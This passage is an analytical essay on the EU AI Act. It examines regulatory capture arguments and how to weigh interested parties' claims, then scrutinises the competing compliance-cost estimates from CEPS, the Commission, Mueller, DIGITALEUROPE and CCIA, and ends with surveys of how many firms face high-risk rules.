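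Part of Yandle's article supports industry's complaint about waste. He stopped assuming that regulators try to minimise the cost to society, and assumed instead that they try to avoid making mistakes, spending effort on enforcement and annoying legislators. Simple rules that treat everyone alike are easy for an official to enforce, even when they are expensive to follow. His example is American petrochemical plants, which had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money. Raposo makes a similar objection to AI standards that must suit hospitals, police forces and schools alike.

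### Why large firms object anyway

Airbus, Siemens and Meta have all complained about the AI Act, although big companies should at least tolerate fixed costs if these burden small firms most. In a hypothetical example, one firm has sales of €2 million a year, another has sales of €2 billion, and each keeps 10% of its sales as profit.

| Invented rule | Firm with €2 million in sales | Firm with €2 billion in sales |
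|---|---|---|
| Paperwork costing €200,000 a year | 10% of sales, all of its profit | 0.01% of sales, 0.1% of its profit |
| Human checks costing 3% of sales | €60,000, 30% of its profit | €60 million, 30% of its profit |
| Ban on a product that only the large firm sells | Nothing | €40 million, 20% of its profit |

The paperwork rule may put the small firm out of business, but the large firm gains little from that. Suppose 30 firms of the smaller size close and the large firm picks up a tenth of their sales. That adds €6 million in sales and €600,000 in profit, or €400,000 after the cost of its own paperwork. Extra software licences cost little to supply, so the profit could be perhaps €4.8 million if the firm keeps 80% of the new sales. Even that is less than a tenth of what it loses under the 3% rule. A large firm therefore has much less to gain from rules with fixed costs than it has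 to lose from rules whose costs grow with sales or rules that interfere with its business model. It will probably oppose a law that contains all three kinds of rule.

The AI Act's requirements for technical documentation and conformity assessment impose mostly fixed costs. The costs of human oversight and monitoring grow with use, although much of that work falls on deployers. The Act's ban on certain practices and its copyright duties for model providers limit what a company may sell or how it may build it. The maximum fine for a large company also grows with its turnover.

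Several other things reduce the large firm's advantage:

- The fixed cost applies to each system, so a manufacturer with 200 high-risk products pays it up to 200 times, though it can reuse some of the work.
- A large firm's most dangerous competitors may be as big as it is, and they can afford the paperwork too.
- Companies that sell computing power and models to start-ups lose customers when start-ups close.

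An economist at a US think tank told Wei and his co-authors, whose study comes up below, that the idea of regulation as a barrier to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to the largest models, because training them already costs billions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

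When a company with billions in sales campaigns hard against a rule and complains mostly about paperwork, the paperwork is unlikely to be its main worry, and it makes sense to look for a burden in the rule that grows with its sales. When the same company speaks on behalf of start-ups, it may well be right that fixed costs hurt them. But relief limited to small firms would solve that problem, so one could ask whether the company would accept only that relief. The signatories of the July 2025 letter asked for a pause that covered all firms.

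### When to believe an interested party

A firm knows its own costs better than any regulator does, so regulators can't simply ignore what it says. But it also gains by exaggerating. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this problem with a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender can still convey information, but only roughly.

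In a hypothetical example, complying with a rule costs a firm between nothing and €400,000, with every amount equally likely. Only the firm knows the amount. The authority wants to grant relief equal to the true cost, but the firm wants €50,000 more. If the authority believed the exact figures firms reported, every firm would add €50,000 to its true cost. The authority would start subtracting €50,000, firms would add more, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

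Firms can still credibly send a less precise message. Suppose they can say only "low" or "high", and the authority grants €50,000 for "low" and €250,000 for "high". A firm whose true cost is €100,000 wants €150,000, which is halfway between the two grants, so it is indifferent between them. Firms with lower costs do better by saying "low" and firms with higher costs by saying "high", so no firm gains by lying, and the grants are right on average. If firms wanted only €10,000 more than their true cost, they could credibly distinguish four cost ranges instead of two. If they wanted €100,000 more, the authority would learn nothing from their messages.

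This helps in interpreting the figures for AI Act costs. Bonefeld-Dahl's figure of several hundred thousand euros and the European AI Forum's of tens of thousands both come from people who want lighter rules. An official might reasonably conclude that the cost isn't trivial, but would be unwise to use either number in a budget.

All this assumes that firms can claim anything without penalty and that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts that assumption with another branch of the theory, in which the sender can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Firms then tend to disclose their evidence voluntarily. Those with the highest costs show their invoices so that the authority doesn't take them for average. The authority concludes that the silent firms have lower costs, so the firms with the highest costs in that group show theirs too, and the process repeats. If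 a company has good records and won't show them, its costs are probably lower than it claims. But it may have another reason, such as keeping prices from competitors, and for most high-risk systems complete records don't exist yet.

These models and the economics above suggest a few tests for a company's or trade association's statement:

- Does the speaker pay something for making it? Opening the books to an auditor is costly, and a firm that is bluffing would avoid it. Keeping a product out of Europe is costly too.
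- Do people with opposite interests agree? Industry and the digital-rights groups both accepted that the harmonised standards were late, though they disagreed about who was to blame. Forty-eight associations that sign one statement because they all want the same relief are much weaker evidence.
- Can anyone check it afterwards? DIGITALEUROPE's warning that the full set of standards might not exist before December 2026 contains a date. Bonefeld-Dahl's forecast of a 20% fall in AI investment doesn't.
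- Does it hurt the speaker's own case? DIGITALEUROPE's footnote on the drawback of scrapping common specifications deserves more trust than the paragraph it qualifies.

### Capture theory applied to AI

The most careful attempt so far to apply these ideas to AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, which draws on 17 interviews held in January and February of that year. The interviewees were government staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, with three from EU organisations and one from a British one. The researchers define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, which excludes both influence alone and bad policy that industry didn't help bring about.

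They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which ones mattered in AI. These came up most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems policymakers discuss, or offering a company's voluntary policy as a template for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, trade associations |
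| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research, or supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data, or publicising only good examples |
| Status | 7 | Policymakers' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content and close relations with journalists |

Stigler's followers would expect large AI companies to seek strict rules that keep out newcomers. Most of the interviewees instead feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors. Some described companies that back regulation. One said a large firm may want its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them, and another thought some companies sincerely care about public safety.

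The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random and contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviewees were probably inclined to be suspicious of industry. Even so, most of them did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and the researchers warn against claiming that they had.

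In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 capture mechanisms and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters and 25 from a collection they had gathered themselves. They found 249 instances. The most common arguments accompanying them were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15).

This method can't distinguish true complaints from false ones. The researchers list "unclear or fragmented rules" among the narratives that justify capture, yet EU lawmakers have accepted one such complaint, about the late standards. Some of the mechanisms, such as ignoring privacy law, may be serious offences without being capture in Wei's sense. The labels are also hard to apply. Two annotators read each article separately, and before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for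 only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The researchers say they don't measure how much capture occurs or what it causes.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific theory, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. It counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US agencies on 40 AI dockets. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. The paper concludes that public comments alone give little support to the theory.

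The result doesn't cover private meetings, and a count of citations is a poor measure of what firms know best, since a company has no journal article to cite for its own compliance costs. But it weakens one common picture of industry lobbying. It also gives regulators a reason to ask for more evidence, because companies that call for evidence-based policy could supply some themselves.

### Easy to allege, hard to prove

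Each side can accuse the other of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hurrying to regulate AI may lead to capture, because lawmakers must rely on the dominant companies' expertise. Birhane and colleagues see capture as a reason to defend regulation. Wei and colleagues add that some companies' accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, and cite statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as examples.

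Companies aren't the only ones with interests in regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could try to sway an AI regulator to protect their jobs from the technology. Richard Epstein's essay in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) claims in its title that interest-group politics thrives but "Industry Often Comes Second". Governments want a national AI champion. Notified bodies earn fees from inspections, and law firms from explaining the rules. Yandle thought that officials would bring more enforcement cases if those cases raised their career earnings. Campaign groups need donors and members, and can show them a law they fought for as an achievement. Birhane's laboratory lists several foundations among its funders, including the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate. Having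 an interest doesn't make the laboratory's counts or Meta's complaints wrong.

These interests differ in size, though. A rights group doesn't earn €60 million a year from winning an argument about the AI Act, so it can't justify spending as much on the campaign. Olson's reasoning therefore still gives some cause to look harder at industry, but the tests for testimony apply equally to a campaign group that says deleting a clause will hurt people.

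Proving capture takes several steps. Daniel Carpenter, a scholar of regulation whom Tran and colleagues cite, argues that a rule may match what a group wanted without capture, because officials may have reached the same view for their own reasons. An investigator would have to show what officials planned before the lobbying, what the companies asked for, and that the request changed the outcome. Investigators can sometimes establish this from drafts, emails and meeting records. They would also have to show that the change left the public worse off, which requires estimating the harm that the original rule would have prevented. Wei's interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation and legal certainty, so they might well disagree about what counts as worse off.

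## Models of what compliance costs

Cost estimates for the AI Act's high-risk rules still come from models, most of which start from one study that the Commission paid for in 2021. Industry groups and the Commission have used it to produce very different figures. The study's tables are public, so anyone can check how they derived each figure.

### How a cost model works

The usual method, the Standard Cost Model, was developed in the Netherlands to measure administrative work. The modeller lists the tasks that a rule creates, estimates the hours for each, multiplies the hours by a wage and adds the cost of anything the firm has to buy. Multiplying this cost per product by the number of products the rule covers gives the cost for the whole economy. The modeller also subtracts the cost of work that firms would do without the law, called the business-as-usual share.

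Suppose a new rule makes firms test a product and write up the results. Each product takes 50 hours of work at €32 an hour and €400 of software, which comes to €2,000. With 10,000 products on the market, the total is €20 million. If the rule covers only one product in ten, the total falls to €2 million, and if firms also already do 40% of the required work, it falls to €1.2 million. Modellers can spend months refining the hours and wages, but in this example the total depends far more on how many products the rule covers and how much of the work firms already do, and both are harder to find out.

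### The 2021 study

The Commission hired the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to estimate the cost of complying with its planned AI law. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) uses the German government's version of the model, which comes with standard times for administrative tasks. It assumes a wage of €32 an hour, the average for information and communication firms, and a system that costs €170,000 to develop. The text of the law wasn't available yet, so the study estimates the cost of five requirements from a 2020 Commission policy paper.

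| Requirement | Hours (rounded) | Labour at €32 an hour | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

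The study's estimate for human oversight includes a tenth of a data scientist's working year (€6,400), €500 of software and 27 hours for hiring, upgrades and training. The total for all five requirements is 17% of the development cost. Most of the experts at a workshop on the study thought €32 an hour was too low a wage for AI specialists. Doubling it would raise the total to about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost.

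Renda and colleagues then reduced the cost to account for business as usual. They ranked 17 sectors by how heavily each relied on data, using a 2016 index, and assumed that data-heavy sectors were better prepared. They capped the saving at half of the cost, gave the IT industry the full half, and let the other sectors catch up by 2025. This lowered the 2025 cost by 36%, to €18,629 per system. The size of the reduction depends on the cap and the speed of catching up, which the researchers chose rather than measured.

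They also assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, while noting that the true share was unknown. For the EU in 2025, the calculation runs like this:

1. The higher of two market forecasts put AI investment at €66.3 billion, the equivalent of about 390,000 systems at €170,000 each.
2. At €29,277 per system, compliance would cost €11.4 billion.
3. Subtracting the business-as-usual share leaves €7.3 billion.
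4. Counting only the 10% that are high-risk leaves €726 million.

Under the lower market forecast, the estimate is €347 million. The study's range for the global AI industry is €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion, assuming EU rules applied to every high-risk system worldwide.

A firm without a quality management system faces a separate and much larger cost. The study estimates that setting one up and taking one product through assessment costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year, most of it for one full-time employee. These figures come from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips, who described a medical-device maker with 100 staff. Philips would gain from lighter rules, but six of the 11 people who responded at the workshop considered his figures the most realistic.

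Renda and colleagues scaled Cobbaert's numbers down for smaller firms by treating about half of the set-up and audit costs as fixed. A firm of 50 people would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product, or €159,000 to €202,000 if it already had a quality management system.

### What the study leaves out

The largest omission is the cost of external lawyers and consultants. Many companies told the researchers that they would need lawyers for every compliance task, and small firms would need them most. The researchers found hourly rates of €250 to €1,600, but nobody could say how many hours a firm would need. At those rates, 100 hours would cost €25,000 to €160,000, which could exceed everything in the table. The researchers also left out what a firm loses while it waits for certification, and most of the one-off cost of adjusting to a new law.

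The study probably overstates the cost in one respect. It assumed that an outside body would carry out a conformity assessment of every high-risk system, at €16,800 to €23,000 each. This doubled the estimated 2025 cost for the EU to about €1.5 billion. Under the final Act, most providers of stand-alone systems do this assessment themselves.

The study also predates the rules for general-purpose models. Meta was right that no EU institution had estimated the cost of these rules, but a non-profit working on AI governance had done so for an earlier draft by the European Parliament. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the cost of building such a model, or €70,000 to €1.34 million for a model that costs €100 million. The estimate covers internal and external testing, documentation and a quality management system. The Future Society tried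 to err on the high side by assuming San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months, and a failed first evaluation. But the estimate leaves out the cost of losing material that a copyright policy might prevent a developer from using, which may matter more to a company like Meta than staff costs.

### The Commission's smaller number

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) used the same table and estimated a cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, less than a quarter of €29,277. It dropped the row for robustness and accuracy because any firm has to make sure its product works, and the row for human oversight because the customer pays for that. The remaining three rows add up to about €10,000, from which the Commission subtracted a third for costs firms would have without the regulation.

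The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. On that basis, it put compliance costs for the EU at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for outside checks. It left out the cost of setting up a quality management system, arguing that firms whose products need an outside check already have one.

Some of these choices are reasonable. A company that sells recruitment software would test it even without a law, although perhaps not for bias. Leaving out human oversight is harder to defend, because supervising the software costs the employer money. The Commission estimated this cost at €5,000 to €8,000 a year but excluded it from its summary table.

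In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021), Haataja and Bryson therefore insist on treating the two documents as separate sources, unlike many people who quote "the Commission's own figures". The Italian consultancy Intellera (2022) based its own estimate for small firms on the CEPS study.

### The €31 billion

The best-known estimate comes from Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (July 2021), which projected that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, an arm of the Washington think tank ITIF, whose donors include large technology companies. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to look up the board members of such think tanks before trusting their reports. Within a day of the report's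 release, a headline gave the figure in dollars, and ITIF reposted it as *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021).

That September, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explained where the number had probably come from. Mueller seemed to have applied the 17% to all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025, although the requirements cover only high-risk systems and firms already do part of the work. Adding up the study's yearly figures confirms this:

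| Assumptions | Cost for the EU, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system pays the full 17% | €31.3 billion |
| Only the 10% assumed to be high-risk pays | €3.1 billion |
| The same, minus the business-as-usual share | €2.4 billion |
| The same, with the lower market forecast | €1.0 billion |

The estimate rises from €2.4 billion to €4.4 billion if it includes the study's generous allowance for outside assessment. CEPS was defending its own work, which the Commission had paid for, and it accepted that researchers could dispute its assumption that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. But the €31 billion figure depends on every AI system being high-risk, which nobody in the dispute argued.

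Mueller replied that his figure included quality management systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*. Those systems explain another of his numbers, the "up to €400,000" for a small firm in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which looks like €330,000 plus €71,400. They don't explain the €31 billion, because the 17% alone produces it. In *AI investing set to take a hammer blow?*, Carvill reported a figure from Mueller's work of more than €10 billion a year by 2025, which also fits the study's €11.4 billion for all AI.

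Mueller made a better argument when a Commission spokesperson told Tech Monitor that firms would ensure accuracy anyway. He answered that this "undermines the need for the law in the first place". The spokesperson said that safety and rights couldn't depend on companies' good will. Both had a point. A law changes only what firms would not otherwise have done, so the business-as-usual share reduces both its costs and its benefits. If careful firms already do 90% of the work, the Act costs them little and adds very little protection for their customers. Its effect is mainly on careless firms, which also pay the most to comply.

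Mueller's estimate that investment would fall by almost 20% relies on similar reasoning. If a 17% surcharge applied to every system and every firm had a fixed budget, firms would have about 15% less to spend on AI itself. If it applied to only a tenth of systems, they would have about 1.5% less. Bonefeld-Dahl's unsourced claim that compliance costs could cut AI investment by 20% may well have come from Mueller's estimate.

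No high-risk duty had applied by December 2025. Some firms had surely spent money preparing, but the costs that Mueller forecast for 2021 to 2025 could not have occurred as he described. Three months later, the €31 billion figure reappeared in the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl's article. Bonefeld-Dahl does not repeat the figure or give a source for it in the article or its notes. The text gives a figure of €3.3 billion a year, which would take more than nine years to add up to €31 billion.

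### DIGITALEUROPE's figures

The €3.3 billion figure is also wrong. *The Executive Brief* from DIGITALEUROPE, which represents 108 large corporations and 41 national trade associations, gives it as the annual cost of complying with the AI Act if 10% of AI products are subject to it, and credits the 2021 study. In the study, €3.3 billion is the upper estimate for the whole world in 2025. The EU estimate on the same assumptions is €347 million to €726 million, so DIGITALEUROPE's figure is about 4.5 times the study's upper estimate for the EU.

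Bonefeld-Dahl's estimate of the cost for a small firm, €320,000 to €600,000, combines two sources. The lower number is the study's €319,000, rounded up, which is the top of the range for a firm of 50 people without a quality management system. She applies it to makers of machines and medical devices, but Renda and colleagues reported that most established medical-device firms have such a system. The study's range for a firm with one is €159,000 to €202,000.

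She also adds up to €150,000 a year in running costs, compared with €71,400 in the study, where they are already included in the first-year figure. In its joint letter, DIGITALEUROPE attributes both the €319,000 and the €150,000 to "the Commission's own analysis". However, the Commission's impact assessment put a small firm's cost at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for conformity assessment.

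The €600,000 comes from a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association, an industry body, and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to an American venture capital firm. According to Bonefeld-Dahl's notes, it consists of €300,000 a year in operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. She calls it an initial cost, but much of it is annual. The letter describes the parts a little differently, and includes 10% to 20% of managers' time. It also states that small firms would lose 30% to 40% of their profit, but doesn't give the profit it assumes. If €600,000 is 40% of the firm's profit, the firm earns €1.5 million a year, or €30,000 per employee. Many start-ups make no profit, so the percentage is meaningless for them and the cost is harder to cover.

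This higher estimate could still be closer to what some firms will pay. The 2021 study left out lawyers and used a low wage, and Kilian and his co-authors wrote later, when firms knew much more about the standards. But if their estimate is realistic, DIGITALEUROPE should present it as an industry estimate and say which of the costs recur.

The article and the letter both put compliance costs at €500 billion a year. According to the footnote, this is DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate, which adjusts a 2014 figure, taken from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, to the current size of the economy. The method assumes that costs grew in step with the economy, so it can't show that they became a heavier burden. The €500 billion covers regulation in general, and the 2021 study's upper estimate for the AI Act would be about 0.15% of it.

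### Fines and lost sales as costs

American technology companies have a bigger number. CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025) announced that EU digital rules cost US companies up to $97.6 billion a year. CCIA is a trade association for computer and communications companies, and its own research centre did the work. The total has three parts:

- $2.2 billion of direct compliance costs, including about $1 billion for the Digital Markets Act and $750 million for the Digital Services Act;
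- up to $62.5 billion of potential fines and penalties;
- $32.9 billion of lost revenue because of restrictions on products.

Only the $2.2 billion, about 2% of the headline figure, is comparable with the other models' estimates in this section. CCIA doesn't itemise the AI Act. The $62.5 billion in potential fines is what five companies would pay each year if each owed the maximum of $12.5 billion. Companies spend money on compliance largely to avoid fines, so it is odd to add the worst case for compliance costs to the worst case for fines.

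CCIA states that its estimate is of losses to American firms, and it doesn't cover what European customers or competitors gained or lost. Lost revenue matters to a company whose product the rules restrict, but revenue isn't profit, and an advertiser who spends less on one platform may spend the money elsewhere.

### The Commission's savings

In 2021 the Commission was proposing the Act and had a reason to make it look cheap. In November 2025 it was proposing the Digital Omnibus, and had a reason to make the savings look large. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) put the savings from the AI part at €297 million to €433 million a year:

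| Change | Calculation | Saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| Drop firms' duty to ensure AI literacy | 222,750 firms × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Wait for standards before applying high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Move some supervision to the AI Office | 62 officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simpler documents for small mid-caps | 1,250 firms × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
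| Drop registration of exempted systems | 1,485 firms × €100 | €148,500 |

More than half of the total saving comes from AI training for staff, even at the top of the range. The number of firms is fairly solid, since the EU has 1.65 million enterprises with at least ten employees and 13.5% of them use AI. The cost of €1,000 per firm is a guess. In a survey of companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early, 36% put the cost of the literacy duty at up to €10,000 a year. Officials chose €1,000, arguing that the average would be much lower because large firms were overrepresented, and that companies train their staff anyway. At €200 per firm, the saving would be €45 million. Lawmakers kept a softer version of the duty, so the actual saving is probably smaller in any case.

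The 34% is the officials' estimate of how much more compliance costs without harmonised standards. In the same survey, 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20% to 50%. The rest, 40%, couldn't say. The officials don't explain how they got from these answers to an average, but this reproduces it:

0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 = 34

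The calculation takes the middle of each range, counts "more than 80%" as 80%, and counts everyone who gave no answer as expecting no increase. Leaving those people out gives an average of about 57%, and savings of €113 million to €340 million. If the officials did calculate it this way, they made their own proposal look worse, which suggests carelessness more than bias. A more serious problem is that the table lists the saving as yearly. Missing standards raise costs only until they arrive, so the saving ends then.

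The figure for small mid-caps doesn't follow from the officials' assumptions. They started with 38,000 companies and assumed that 41% use AI, a third of those also develop it, and a tenth of the developers have to meet the Act's requirements. That makes about 520 firms, not 1,250, and a saving of about €1 million.

Companies and rights groups have argued at length about the requirement that providers register systems on the high-risk list even if they consider them harmless. The Commission estimated that filling in the register entry takes two and a half hours, and that abolishing it would save €148,500 a year across the EU, roughly the cost of two or three employees. If that is even close, time can't be the reason companies object so strongly. They may have other reasons, such as not wanting competitors or journalists to see the entry, but those aren't compliance costs. The amended Act keeps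 the registration.

The officials admitted that they had no reliable data to price the other simplifications, including simpler quality management for small firms, which they expected to help about 7,000 companies.

### Do such forecasts come true?

Economists have compared forecast and actual costs for older rules, mostly environmental ones. The best-known comparison is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000). It covers 28 rules, most of them from the US agencies for the environment and workplace safety, and checks each forecast against what researchers found afterwards. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

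The rest of the paper complicates the common use of this finding as evidence that regulation costs less than industry and governments fear. Overestimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of cleaning up one ton of pollution, were about as common as underestimates, except for rules that used economic incentives. The totals were too high largely because the rules had less effect than forecasters expected. Some firms didn't comply, and some were already doing better than forecasters thought. In those cases the forecasters probably overestimated the benefits as well.

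Harrington returned to the question in 2006 with a larger set of US rules. In *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation*, he found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, with no clear bias in the ratio between them. In Europe, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2006) studied several environmental laws for the Commission and found that forecast costs were often about twice the actual costs.

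This research suggests that, for the AI Act, the €32 wage is a smaller concern than the number of firms that will comply with the high-risk rules. If many providers decide that their systems aren't high-risk, or ignore the Act, both the total cost and the protection will be lower than forecast.

It's less clear that the general pattern of overestimation applies to AI regulation. Factories found cheaper ways to cut pollution than forecasters expected. Firms may also find cheaper ways to write documentation, especially now that language models can draft it, but working out what a vague requirement means could cost more than forecast. The GDPR is the closest comparison. A 2013 study that Renda and colleagues list in their review forecast that the new data protection rules would cost an average small or medium-sized firm €3,000 to €7,200 a year. A survey cited in the Commission's impact assessment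 later found that 40% of such firms had spent more than €10,000 in the first year, and 16% more than €50,000. The comparison is rough, because the forecast used a draft of the law and first-year spending includes one-off costs, but it suggests the forecast was too low. The 2021 AI study was based on even less, a policy paper instead of a draft law, and it left out most one-off costs.

### The missing benefits

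None of the models in this section estimates how much harm the AI Act would prevent. Mueller and DIGITALEUROPE counted only costs. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment discusses safety, discrimination and trust at length, but describes the benefits in words. Its one large figure, in a footnote, comes from the European Parliament's research service, which estimated that common EU rules on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030, compared with separate national rules. This is a forecast of the gains from a bigger single market, and it deserves at least as much suspicion as the €31 billion cost estimate.

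The Commission had a reason for not pricing the rest. It gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if the provider doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women, and argued that the right not to suffer discrimination should prevail over the lost business. On this view, cheaper ways to respect a right are welcome, but no saving justifies dropping it. That position is defensible for discrimination but less convincing for the paperwork, because a form is worthwhile only if it protects someone.

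In 2025 officials took the same approach to postponing the high-risk rules. They acknowledged that this could delay the protection of fundamental rights, and called it proportionate. They estimated how much money firms would save but put no monetary value on the delay in protection, so readers can't tell from the document whether the savings justify the delay.

Even without an estimate of the benefits, a modeller can calculate how large they would need to be to cover the costs. At €726 million a year, the 2021 study's upper estimate without outside assessments, the high-risk rules would cost each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents about €1.60 a year. Suppose a person wrongly refused a job or a loan by a faulty system loses €5,000 on average (an invented figure). The rules would then pay for themselves if they prevented about 145,000 such refusals a year. At DIGITALEUROPE's €3.3 billion,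 they would have to prevent 660,000. Preventing injuries from faulty machines and medical devices would also count, and each injury prevented would be worth much more. To apply this test, researchers would need to know how often high-risk systems make such mistakes today and how many of them the Act's requirements would catch.

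## Surveys and classifications of affected firms

Every total in the cost models depends on an assumed share of AI systems that are high-risk. In November 2025, Commission officials were still using the middle of their 2021 range of 5% to 15%. Researchers have since tried to count the affected firms. The Commission, a foundation and several industry bodies have also asked firms what they find difficult about the Act.

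### One German start-up in four

The largest count so far, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), covers 628 German AI start-ups. Bavaria's digital ministry paid for it through a programme that helps firms comply with the Act.

The firms came from the institute's list of German AI start-ups. Founders can apply to join the list, and the institute's partners, mostly venture capital firms and technology companies, can nominate others. For each firm, a language model searched the web and described what its products do, which gave 2,451 uses in all. Five language models then classified each use under the Act, and the most common answer became its label. Two reviewers checked every label and changed those they thought were wrong.

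Each firm counts once, under its riskiest use. The reviewers couldn't classify 69 firms. Of the other 559:

- 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use;
- 147 (26.3%) had transparency duties but no high-risk use;
- 270 (48.3%) had neither.

None of the firms offered a banned product. The models alone had classified 197 firms as high-risk, but human reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower tier. A founder who asks a chatbot whether the Act covers her product may therefore get an unnecessarily alarming answer.

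The 69 unclear cases show why desk research alone can't determine the share of high-risk cases. One firm sells software that predicts how batteries will behave, which could be high-risk if it performs a safety function. Another tracks people's movements on video for sports clubs and clinics, and its public description doesn't make clear whether it can also identify them. The high-risk share would be 34% if all 69 were high-risk and 23% if none were.

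The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% doesn't apply to German AI start-ups. But the Commission estimated the share of AI systems that are high-risk, while the institute counted firms, so a firm with four products counts as high-risk even if only one of them is. If each of the 142 firms had just one high-risk use, those uses would make up about 6% of the 2,451 uses, within the Commission's range. If most of the firms had several, the share could be far higher. The institute reports only each firm's highest classification, so its figures aren't enough to determine the share of high-risk uses.

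Costs depend on the number of high-risk systems, because a firm has to document each one separately, and on the number of firms, because each sets up a quality management system only once. The quality management system is the larger expense, and the institute's figure, a share of firms, is the better guide to it. In 2025 Commission officials applied the 10%, a share of systems, to firms. They assumed that a third of the 222,750 EU firms that use AI also develop it, and estimated that 10% of those developers, or 7,425, provide high-risk systems. The institute's share would give about 18,900. That is probably too many, because the institute's list contains only firms built around AI, while the Commission's developers would also include firms such as a retailer that writes its own stock-forecasting software.

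The estimate of a quarter is probably also somewhat high for start-ups. The reviewers ignored the exemption for systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk. Officials assumed that this exemption could cover up to a fifth of high-risk systems, and reducing the estimate by a fifth would leave about 20% of firms. The institute also finished its work before lawmakers agreed on the Omnibus. It expected the Omnibus to change only the dates, but the final version narrowed the high-risk category as well.

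The burden is uneven. High-risk firms cluster in health, transport and human resources. Among 111 start-ups that build generative AI, only 14 were high-risk and 66 had transparency duties, so most of them face the cost of labelling output and informing users, but not of a conformity assessment.

The institute reports that investors don't yet seem to treat high-risk start-ups differently. This finding may get more attention than it deserves, because the funding data date from July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force.

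### What firms told the Commission

In 2025, while preparing the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, a scheme for companies that pledge to meet some of the AI Act's requirements early. It also held a public consultation on AI policy and sent a questionnaire to small firms through the Enterprise Europe Network, a business support service.

| | AI Pact survey | Public consultation | Small-firm panel |
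|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 16–30 September | 9 April–4 June | 4 September–16 October |
| Responses | 44 | 230, of which 90 from companies | 106 |
| Who answered | Nearly half had over 750 staff | Companies, associations, citizens and others | Mostly firms with under ten staff; a third were Greek |
| Most frequent complaint | Ambiguous rules and lack of guidance (75%) | Missing standards, guidance and tools (62 AI developers) | Unclear which rules apply (30%) |
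| Next | Late standards (52.5%) | Unclear which rules apply (52 AI developers) | Access to standards and guidance (18%) |

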